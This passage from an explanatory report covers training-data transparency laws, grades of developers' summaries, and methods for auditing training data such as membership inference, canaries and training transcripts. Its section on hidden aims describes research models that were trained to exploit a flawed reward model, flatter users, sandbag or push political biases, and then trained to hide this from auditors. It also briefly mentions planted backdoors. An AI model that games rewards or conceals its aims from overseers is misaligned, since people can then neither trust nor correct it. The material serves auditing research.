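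Each check assesses one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility (how easily people can obtain and navigate the information) and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. An evaluator gives 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for a poor or missing one, then multiplies the score by the question's weight, which reflects its importance. For example, if a section has three clarity checks with weights of 3, 1 and 1, a summary that is only partly clear on the first and clear on the other two earns 1.5, 1 and 1, which is 3.5 points out of 5, or 70%. The evaluator leaves out questions that don't apply, averages the results and converts the two overall percentages into letter grades.

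Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade in January 2026. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model with an open training corpus, did best, scoring 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. It did well on formalities, with 87% for the transparency of the document as a whole, but got 4% for its account of public datasets and 0% for scraped data. In response to the template's question about data from the web, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". They were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to be its legal summary, since Microsoft did not say so.

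None of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had published a summary by then. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small open-source teams could write a good one, rich companies certainly could. Most of those companies have since published at least one. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website from the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026, of which it had graded 64. The following grades show the range:

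| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

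Only 11 of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or better for usefulness. Most of those came from open-model projects or from companies such as Bria AI, which trained its image model Bria 3.2 only on licensed data and so had less to explain. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The prospect of fines may have persuaded large companies to publish summaries, but most of their summaries are still uninformative.

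The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. Fourteen are Google's, and the others include OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary. The lab may have missed some summaries, and EU rules let several models share one if its content is the same for all of them. But the Commission requires developers to post summaries where people can easily see them, so a summary that specialists cannot find does not serve its purpose. The lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is investigating whether developers have complied.

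Correctness is one of the six qualities graded, but the evaluators score what a developer wrote in each field without an independent record of the training data to check it against. A clear, complete but false summary could therefore score well. A poor grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the scheme treats optional information as mandatory. The weights reflect the evaluators' own judgement of what matters, but the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too wide for a different choice of weights to explain.

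Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, supports the same conclusion. Orr reports that the index's December 2025 edition found the make-up of training data, especially how companies acquire the data, was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. That edition came out before California's law took effect and before the EU could impose fines, so it shows how little companies disclosed under weak pressure but cannot show whether the laws have worked since.

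### Three gaps

Better-written summaries would not satisfy Shen and colleagues, who argue that laws on data transparency fall short in three ways. One is what they call the specification gap, a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it demands. AB 2013, for example, makes developers disclose whether their data include personal information. For a model that learned from billions of web pages, the answer will almost always be yes, which doesn't tell a patient whether her medical details were on one of those pages. To find out, she would need a way to look herself up. The question about copyright has the same weakness, since nearly any large collection of recent text includes copyrighted work.

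A law can require disclosures about training data that no one can check. Shen and colleagues point out that even nutrition labels, to which advocates often compare data summaries, are hard to enforce. A laboratory can measure the salt in a soup, but no similar test extracts a list of sources from a model, because a model can memorize text without ever reproducing it, and the same text may have come from several places. Some facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in the weights. Shen and colleagues suggest that data workers, vendors or consumers who know that a summary is wrong may have to push for these claims to be checked.

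An accurate summary may also fail to change what companies or the public do, which Shen and colleagues call the outcome gap. They cite legal research by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who concluded that most people neither understand compulsory disclosures nor find them useful. They also cite a study of 18 transparency policies, which found that companies found loopholes and that the published information was often poor. This evidence comes from older kinds of disclosure, so it suggests a risk for AI summaries but doesn't measure how well they work.

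Orr objects that summaries describe what went into a dataset but not why. A company may disclose that it crawled the web between two dates without explaining how its crawler chose which pages to visit first. Earlier research has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards tends to make improvised decisions look planned, so outsiders cannot see where the developer could have chosen differently.

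C4's "bad" words filter is a good example of Orr's point. A truthful summary could have mentioned the filter without revealing that it affected dialects unevenly. Better explanations would have helped people question the choice of filter, but they could not have replaced the audit that measured its effect.

Orr's objection applies less to California's law as written than to how companies have responded to it. The law requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. A company can answer that it removed low-quality text to improve performance, but that reason gives a critic little to argue with.

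### What defenders say in reply

Defenders can answer that a summary may be worth having even if few ordinary users read it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a brief supporting California. The institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that large companies control nearly all information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break that monopoly and help people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers and two AI policy organisations told the same court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. They said undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and contaminated benchmarks, meaning test questions that were already in the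 training data. Even a brief disclosure of such contamination could give a buyer reason to distrust a high score.

A summary also puts the developer on record. Someone who later learns that the developer scraped a site it did not mention, or started collecting data earlier than it said, has a specific statement to challenge that they would not have if the developer had published nothing.

The best defence of the EU's approach is that some developers have made it work. Apertus and GPT-6 Astra fall under the same template, so a summary can be far more informative than most companies have made theirs. Blankvoort and colleagues think the template is partly at fault because its free-text questions invite very different kinds of answers, and they recommend a more structured form. The Commission expects to revise the template. Sixty-four graded summaries also give the AI Office examples of good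 practice that did not exist when the duty began.

Apertus is a convenient example, though, because its corpus was already open. Its makers had little to lose by describing it well, and anyone who doubts the description can check it against the data. The summaries that people most need to check come from companies that keep their data secret. A stricter template would make these companies say more about their data, but outsiders would still have to take most of it on trust.

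### Nine magazine issues

Courts have powers that readers of a summary lack, as a copyright case against Meta shows. The copyright owners wanted to know which magazines Meta had used to train its AI, and the company identified nine issues, spanning 17 years. At a hearing in September 2026, a federal judge in California told Meta's lawyer that the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A single monthly magazine publishes 204 issues in 17 years, so nine looks very low for a company that trains on enormous amounts of text. The judge expressed doubt but did not find that Meta was hiding anything.

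Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 would have required Meta to list individual issues, so its public summaries could not have exposed the problem. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand specific answers and point out when they look implausible. A judge can then order the company to search again or to produce records. The company can still keep its trade secrets, because a court can let the opposing lawyers examine material while forbidding them to publish it. In its motion, xAI cites an order protecting training data in a case against OpenAI as evidence that courts take such secrets seriously.

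Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to check a developer's account, and someone has to suspect enough to bring one. The novelist could learn from a summary that a company trained on books, which might give her a reason to sue, but she would still need the money. The judge also doubted Meta because nine was such an unlikely number. If Meta had listed 900 issues and left out another 100, the list would have looked much more believable, and the copyright owners might never have noticed what was missing.

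## The view that the finished model should be tested

Many researchers in privacy, copyright and AI safety would rather test the finished model than rely on anything its developer publishes. Developers often won't say what was in the data, and sometimes they don't know. LAION, for example, did not know about the abuse images its filters had missed. The weights, however, come from the data the developer actually used, even if the developer has described that data badly. An outsider can also run some tests without the developer's cooperation. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test for detecting possible copyright infringement and data leaks.

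People want to test for different things. A novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books. A bank buying a model may want to confirm that the developer did not use data whose licence forbids training. Safety researchers worry about aims that a model picked up in training, which may not correspond to any particular text.

The tests an outsider can run depend on their access to the model. Most chatbots return only text. Some developers also let programmers see the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its inner workings. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that in a legal dispute, a trusted third party could obtain the token probabilities even if the public cannot.

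### Scoring a single text

The simplest form of membership inference flags a text as training data if its average log-likelihood per token is above a cut-off. Maini and colleagues point out that this test produces many false positives, because some text is easy to predict whether or not it was in the training data. Medicine leaflets routinely include the instruction to keep the product out of the reach of children, so a model would assign that sentence a high probability even in a leaflet written yesterday.

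Comparing the model with a reference model, which has not trained on the text, corrects for this. The tester scores the text with both models and subtracts:

membership score = (average log-likelihood under the target model) − (average log-likelihood under the reference model)

Suppose the zorvadine leaflet contains the sentence "Never take zorvadine with grapefruit juice", and each word is one token. The probabilities in this table are invented:

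| Token | Target: probability | Target: logarithm | Reference: probability | Reference: logarithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0 |
| take | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0 |
| zorvadine | 0.004 | −5.52 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 1.39 |
| with | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| grapefruit | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1.39 |
| juice | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
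| Total | | −14.26 | | −17.73 | 3.47 |

Dividing the totals by six gives averages of about −2.4 and −3.0, so the membership score is about 0.6. The target model assigns the sentence 32 times the probability that the reference model does, and the whole difference comes from three words. If both models gave the warning about children an average of −0.5, the simple test would rank that warning far above the zorvadine sentence, but its membership score would be 0 because the target model assigns it no more probability than the reference model does.

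A suitable reference model is hard to find. Ideally it would match the target in everything except the text in question, and Banaei and colleagues came close to this in their controlled study of OLMo 2. An outsider usually has to use a less closely matched model and, as Hallinan and colleagues note, can't easily tell whether that model has memorized the text too. Maini and colleagues used models trained only on AI-written or freely licensed text. Their training data is unlikely to include a given novel, but the models differ from the target in many other ways, and those differences also affect the score.

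Min-K% does not need a reference model. It averages the log-likelihood of only the least probable tokens in a text. The reasoning is that a text new to the model usually contains a few very surprising words, and training on the text makes those words less surprising. In the example, a tester who kept the least probable third of the tokens would average "zorvadine" and "Never" and get −4.7 for the target model. The reference model in the table, which had not trained on the leaflet, would score −5.4.

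A refinement called Min-K%++ also accounts for the model's uncertainty at each token. From the token's log-probability, it subtracts the average log-probability of all possible next tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and then divides by the standard deviation. An improbable token therefore gets a low score only if the model gave a high probability to some other token.

### When the model returns only text

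None of these scores is available for a chatbot that returns only text. Hallinan and colleagues instead give the model the opening of a document, ask it to continue many times, and measure how closely the continuations resemble the real ending. One of their measures, coverage, is the share of the real ending that appears in the model's version in runs of at least a chosen number of words. Suppose the leaflet continues "grapefruit juice because the drug may build up", and the model writes "grapefruit juice because it may build up in the blood". If the minimum run is three words, "grapefruit juice because" and "may build up" both count, which is six of the eight words in the real ending, so coverage is 75%. The tester then combines the scores from all the attempts, for example by taking the highest, and flags the document if the result is above a cut-off.

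On a set of Wikipedia articles, this method reached an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5. An earlier method, which asks the model to pick the original text from among paraphrases, scored 0.55. Results tended to improve as the team collected more continuations. Newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o were harder to test, which Hallinan and colleagues see as a sign of better privacy protection.

If the model is open-weight, a tester can also train it to reconstruct the text. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, reward a copy of the model when its continuations resemble a real ending, and then measure how well it reproduces each ending. They expect the model to reproduce text already in its weights more easily than new text. To limit the risk that this extra training teaches the model the text in question, they mix the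 right ending with endings from other documents and reward a match with any of them.

Yin and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.7% over the next best method. Their method had an AUC of 0.606 on a difficult test that compared old and revised versions of the same Wikipedia articles, while most other methods did no better than guessing. It reached 0.924 when distinguishing scientific papers in Olmo 3's corpus from papers outside it, although the papers outside were also newer.

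Extraction, which researchers have used on whole books, is a much stricter test. In the standard version, the tester gives the model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. If a model had an even chance of guessing each token in a passage it had never seen, its chance of getting all 50 right would be about one in a thousand trillion. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) accepts extraction as sound evidence for this reason, provided the passage isn't predictable. However, the test misses most training text because models memorize so little of it.

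### Planting a marker

A tester can put a random marker, which researchers call a canary, in a text before publishing it and later check whether a model recognises the marker. This lets the tester know the false-positive rate without having to estimate it.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. When a new model comes out, the publisher can calculate how probable the model finds the article's real number, do the same for all the other nine-digit numbers, and rank them. If the developer did not train on the article, the model's ranking has nothing to do with the number that the publisher happened to draw. The real number is then as likely to be in one place in the ranking as in any other. If there are *N* possible numbers, the chance that the real one lands in the top *k* by luck is therefore:

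false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

With a billion possible numbers, the chance that the real one ranks in the top 1,000 by luck is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't have to test all billion. It can instead compare the real number with 999 others drawn at random, and the chance that the real number ranks first by luck is one in 1,000.

The calculation works even if the model is biased toward certain numbers, such as those that end in zero, because the publisher drew the number at random. It would not work if the publisher had chosen the number by hand or based it on the date. A positive result doesn't show which website the developer got the article from.

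Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, looked for canaries that models memorize more easily. They put 1,000 canaries into the data used to fine-tune several small models (that is, to train them further on a narrower dataset). Each canary was an ordinary piece of text ending in one secret token, so the secrets made up only about 0.003% of the tokens. Earlier researchers had chosen secret tokens at random, but Panda and colleagues got better results by adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary and using them only in the canaries. Training on ordinary text constantly adjusts how a model handles common tokens, whereas the model could learn when to use the new tokens only from the canaries.

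On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, a test detected 49.6% of the canaries used in training when they were made with new vocabulary tokens and 4.2% when they were made with random tokens, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. For these figures, the model was trained to predict only the secret token. Detection fell when the model also had to learn the surrounding text, as it does in pretraining. For Pythia 1.4B, it fell from 64% to 35% on a set of restaurant reviews. An outside author could not use this method, because only the developer can add tokens to the vocabulary.

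Developers can use canaries to check their own privacy measures. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result. For a chosen number ε, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. Panda and colleagues trained models with ε set to 4, which allows a factor of about 55, and used canaries to show that the true ε was at least about 1, a factor of 2.7. A leak larger than the limit would have revealed an error in the program or the mathematics. But the audit found nothing when training went through the canaries only once.

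A canary that stands out is easiest to detect, but it may provide little information about ordinary data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. Strange canaries indicate how much a model could leak in the worst case, while canaries that resemble real records are better for reassuring people that data like theirs are safe.

Planting also cannot help with models that have already been trained. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using random strings that were already in the data. Program code and technical forums contain many hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, so a tester can check whether a model assigns higher probability to the original strings than to new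 ones. Rossi and colleagues found tens of thousands of such strings in public training corpora and, in tests on the Pythia and OLMo models, correctly identified training datasets with no false positives. The method suits a collection of code much better than a novel, which is unlikely to contain any hashes.

### Testing a whole collection

A novelist can test whether a company trained on her books without proving that it used any particular paragraph. If it did train on them, it probably used thousands of paragraphs, and a test can combine weak evidence from all of them. Suppose training raises a paragraph's score by 0.05 on average, while scores vary by about 0.5 from one paragraph to the next, so that a single paragraph provides almost no evidence. With 1,000 published and 1,000 unpublished paragraphs, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is only about 0.022, so a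 difference of 0.05 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

Maini and colleagues call this approach dataset inference. The novelist provides published passages and comparable passages that the developer could not have seen, such as unused drafts. The tester divides both sets in half, runs 52 membership tests on the first halves, and fits a simple statistical model to find which combination of tests best separates the published passages from the unseen ones. The tester then uses that combination to score the second halves and calculates a p-value, which is the chance of so large a difference in scores if the developer had not used the published passages.

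The team tried this on Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and has 20 parts, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. With 1,000 texts from each part, the test distinguished training text from unused text every time, with p-values below 0.1. That threshold is looser than the usual 0.05, but many of the p-values were far smaller. The test found no difference when both sets were unused. The main requirement is that the two sets be alike except that one was published and the other stayed private. Rejected drafts may not be similar enough to the published text if the author rejected them for being worse.

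This version also needs the model's token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a method that does not need them. The tester trains the model further on part of the suspect collection and observes how much its output changes on the rest. The output changes more if the model had already been trained on the collection.

In some disputes the claimant has to say which works a company used. Strike 3, a film company, accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 of its films, with possible damages of more than $350 million. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, cite this case as a reason to produce a list of works with a known limit on the share of wrong entries. Their method, PTDI, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, starts from any membership score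 and a set of texts that the model certainly did not train on. Each suspect text gets a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of unseen texts that look at least as familiar to the model) / (1 + number of unseen texts)

If only four of 999 unseen texts look as familiar as the suspect text, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. PTDI then estimates what share of the suspect texts the developer used. Texts from outside the training data have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while training texts rarely have p-values near 1, so the number of p-values near 1 indicates how many suspect texts were not used. If PTDI estimates that 40% were used, it multiplies every p-value by 0.6.

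The last step is a standard one in statistics, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose there are five suspect texts and the claimant will accept a list that is 10% wrong on average. The procedure puts the p-values in order and compares them with limits that rise in equal steps to 0.10:

| Text | Original p-value | After multiplying by 0.6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
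| B | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

It finds the last text whose p-value is within its limit and lists every text up to and including that one. With the original p-values, the list would contain A and B. After the adjustment, it also contains C.

On one set of Wikipedia articles, Liu and colleagues aimed for 5% wrong entries and got 4.94%, while an earlier method got 13.11%. Their proof applies to long lists and assumes that the unseen texts are of the same kind as the suspect texts that the developer did not use. A list that meets the target may still not be useful. Their example of how many more training texts their adjustment finds used a target of 50%, so half of the list could have been wrong.

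### Showing that data were not used

The bank needs evidence that the developer did not use certain data. A failed search for evidence of use is not enough, because the search can miss data that was used. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) trained a small Pythia model on five datasets and then applied dataset inference, which detected only two of them.

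Shetty and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan, designed a test called PRISM for this purpose. Two language models that have not trained on a collection of texts will rank those texts in much the same order, from most to least surprising. Training one of the models on the collection changes its ranking. The team compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For a set of Wikipedia texts, the correlation was 0.84 when neither model had trained on them and 0.25 after one had.

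The tester starts with a reference model that is too old to have been trained on the collection. They then train a copy of it on the collection, while also training it to imitate the target model. This copy approximates what the target would be like if its developer had used the collection. If the target's order agrees more closely with the original reference model's order than with the copy's, that is evidence that the developer did not use the collection.

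PRISM correctly found that four Pythia models had not trained on any of eight datasets, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. It did not wrongly rule out training for the model that had trained on all eight. When the team tested that model on texts they had held back, PRISM ruled out training on seven of the eight sets and was inconclusive on the other. It needed only about 150 documents.

PRISM's results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. With either of two smaller reference models, Shetty and colleagues got p-values below their threshold for three of the four datasets they tried, even though the target had trained on them. A bank relying on those results would have wrongly concluded that the developer had not used the data. PRISM also can't handle a collection that the developer used only in part.

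### Estimating the mix of sources

Other researchers want to know what a corpus was made of, for example how much was code and how much was books. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimate this from text the model writes in response to neutral prompts. They assume that a model writes each kind of text in roughly the style of the examples it learned from, so a program can sort its output into categories.

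The program makes mistakes, but Luo and colleagues measure them first on text of known origin and then correct for them. Suppose there are only two categories, and the program correctly labels 90% of code but also labels 20% of web text as code. If it labels 34% of the model's output as code, the true share *x* must satisfy:

0.9*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.34

This gives *x* = 0.2, so about 20% of the output is really code. With more categories, the method solves for all their shares at once.

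Luo and colleagues tested LLMSurgeon on models whose developers had published the mix of training data. They measured the overlap between the estimated and real proportions, where 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was 79–95% for six broad categories, 62–66% for 17 narrower ones and 30% for 87 programming languages. Similar sources are hard to tell apart. When the team tried to separate C4 from Common Crawl, the larger web collection it was made from, the overlap for one model fell from 95% to 42%.

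Even a high overlap can hide large errors. The overlap for Olmo 3 was 86%, but guessing that all the data came from the web would have scored 77%. LLMSurgeon estimated the share of web text accurately, at 75.4% against a real 76.9%, but it put books at 3.4% when the real figure was 12.6%, and Wikipedia at 8.3% when it was 0.04%. Luo and colleagues also warn that extensive post-training can change what a model writes and so distort the estimate. And the method can't detect a type of source that is missing from its list of categories.

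LLMSurgeon may be more useful for detecting a large amount of one kind of material. The team trained small models on corpora that were 5%, 10% or 20% toxic text, and LLMSurgeon estimated the toxic shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. They suggest using such estimates to decide which models to examine more carefully.

### Looking for hidden aims

Text tests are little help with dispositions, such as an aim that a model has learned to conceal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise to test whether investigators could discover such an aim. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that they trained a language model using a flawed reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training. The language model learned to exploit the flaws to get high scores, and they trained it further to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it,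 according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later exercise, other researchers looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, but interacting with the models from the outside was not enough to identify them.

People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models to examine. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some learned the behaviour from thousands of example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained every model, in one of two ways, not to admit to the behaviour.

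The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now over a year old. It could converse with each model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. Three of the tools try to get past the model's training as a chatbot. One makes the model continue a plain piece of text, another makes it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third forces it to begin its answer with particular words. These helped only when a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts:

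| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model supplying prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a second model supplying prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words, with a second model supplying prompts | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts. The generated users came close to revealing the training data, but tracing a behaviour to the particular examples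 that caused it requires training-data attribution.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less successful overall, but they sometimes gave useful hints. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation. A tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable concepts pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. Having the model continue plain text worked better still, succeeding in 15 of 16.

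Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. The investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is more like the models that auditors will have to examine in future. They add that behaviours implanted by brief training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

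*Spilling the Beans* instead trains the model to report its own aims. The auditor doesn't need the training data or access to the model's internal activity, but must be able to train the model further. The auditor also has to decide whether to believe the confession. In AuditBench, the models that the team had altered to be more honest often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

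## The view that the training run should leave checkable evidence

A developer can publish one corpus and train its model on another. If a company shows the novelist a corpus that doesn't contain her books, she can't tell whether the model was trained on it. Tests of the finished model may detect some of the texts it learned from, but they can't show that a list of texts is complete. Some researchers therefore want evidence that a particular corpus produced a particular set of weights, and most would collect that evidence during training.

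Honest developers can also misreport what a model was trained on. Pythia 2.8B deduped is an open model that researchers often use to study training. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong evidence that it was trained on the version with duplicates. Searching the data could not have revealed the mistake, because both versions were public and the question was which one the developers had used.

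### A transcript of training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer show an outside checker which data produced a model. It builds on an older scheme, Proof-of-Learning, in which the checker repeats parts of the training. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts Proof-of-Learning for scientific research, notes that people later found ways to forge Proof-of-Learning records with less computation than honest training requires.

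The developer gives the checker a transcript of the run. It contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 updates. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the procedure relies on three checks that need less.

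One safeguard makes it hard for the developer to invent a false training transcript afterwards. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every document and combines the hashes into a single number, called a seed. A public program uses the seed to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing even one character of one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order. To pass off a cleaner corpus as the real one, the developer would have to find one that produces an order matching the checkpoints, and the only known way to do that is by guessing.

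Next, the checker looks for signs that each segment of training used the listed data. A model temporarily fits the texts it has just trained on, which Choi and colleagues measure like this:

memorization of a text = (log-likelihood of the text) − (average log-likelihood of texts held out of training)

On average, this score peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the text. If the peak is missing, the developer may have made up the checkpoint. The checker needs to test only about 1% of the texts in each segment, and Choi and colleagues estimate that checking takes 1.3% as much computing as training.

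Finally, the checker re-runs any suspicious segments. They load one checkpoint, train on the listed data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small rounding differences between computers prevent an exact match, so they calculate an error:

reproduction error = (distance between the re-run weights and the reported weights) / (average distance of the two from the previous checkpoint)

If both sets of weights moved about 100 units from the previous checkpoint and ended up 5 units apart, the error is 0.05. The checker rejects the segment if the error is well above what rounding would produce.

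The checker can also use memorization to detect that a developer left data out. The checker measures how much each text's score rose during a segment and finds the level below which 10% of the held-out texts fall. If the model trained on the whole segment, hardly any of the segment's texts should fall below that level. If the developer secretly skipped half of them, 10% of the skipped texts will fall below it, just as with the held-out texts. That is 5% of the segment, and dividing 5% by 10% gives the skipped share, 0.5. This result is an upper limit, because a few texts that the model did train on may also fall below the level. The checker has to re-run the segment to confirm the cheating.

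### Ways to cheat

Choi and colleagues considered several ways for a developer to falsify a transcript:

| Cheating strategy | What could expose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing starting weights or forging data so that honest training appears to end at the real model | The seed fixes the starting weights and the order | Blocked in theory |
| Joining the records of two different runs | The weights jump suddenly, and the model has no memory of earlier segments | Caught |
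| Inventing checkpoints by averaging real ones | The model shows no memorization of the listed data | Caught |
| Leaving out declared data | Too many texts show no sign of training | Flagged even when only 5% was missing |
| Adding a lot of undeclared data | The weights change more than expected, and a re-run gives a different result | Caught with 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more of a different kind |
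| Adding a little undeclared data to a few segments | Nothing reliable | Missed |

The last strategy matters most to the novelist, whose books would be a tiny part of any modern corpus. The memorization test doesn't detect added data, because the checker doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also can't find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants with a small amount of extra data.

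Other gaps remain. A developer might disguise extra training by secretly making smaller updates than it reported, or might combine several kinds of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the 2023 work did not consider dishonest training code, such as code that quietly pulls a model towards one the developer has already trained. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot calculate the seed from data that don't exist until the model produces them. This limitation has become more serious since 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training.

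### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) closes the largest of these gaps by recording every update instead of saving occasional checkpoints. A program that runs alongside the training stores fingerprints of the weights before and after each update, and of the data used for it. It fingerprints the weights by multiplying them by fixed sets of random numbers and hashing the results, which is quick enough to do at every update. The weight fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so the developer can't add extra training between them. Each record also includes a code calculated from the previous record, so an altered record would no longer match the code in the next one.

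The program then repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared code and data produce the recorded weights. If it checks each update with probability *p* and the developer cheats on *k* updates, the chance that it checks none of the false ones is:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If each update has a 1% chance (*p*) of being checked, a developer who cheats on 10 updates has a 90% chance of escaping the checks, but one who cheats on 500 has only a 0.7% chance. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, checking 1% of updates caught added, missing and substituted data almost every time, provided there was enough of it to poison a model according to earlier research. Choi and colleagues' method often failed to detect the added data.

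The largest model in the experiments had 2 billion weights. Recording lengthened its training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. Because the records contain fingerprints of the data, someone can also check whether a particular passage was in the training stream. This is close to the lookup the novelist needs, with the advantage of using a record made during training. An exact fingerprint would still miss a copy with small changes.

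The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and make what they call an engineering assumption, that the developer can't alter or imitate the program. A determined company with full control of its machines would be well placed to try. A cryptographic proof could replace the assumption, but would be slower.

### The order of the data

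Kuditipudi and colleagues discovered the Pythia mistake with a test that needs only the order of a model's training data. Banaei and colleagues found that documents lose much of their effect on a model as training continues. A model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in its training than to equally predictable earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

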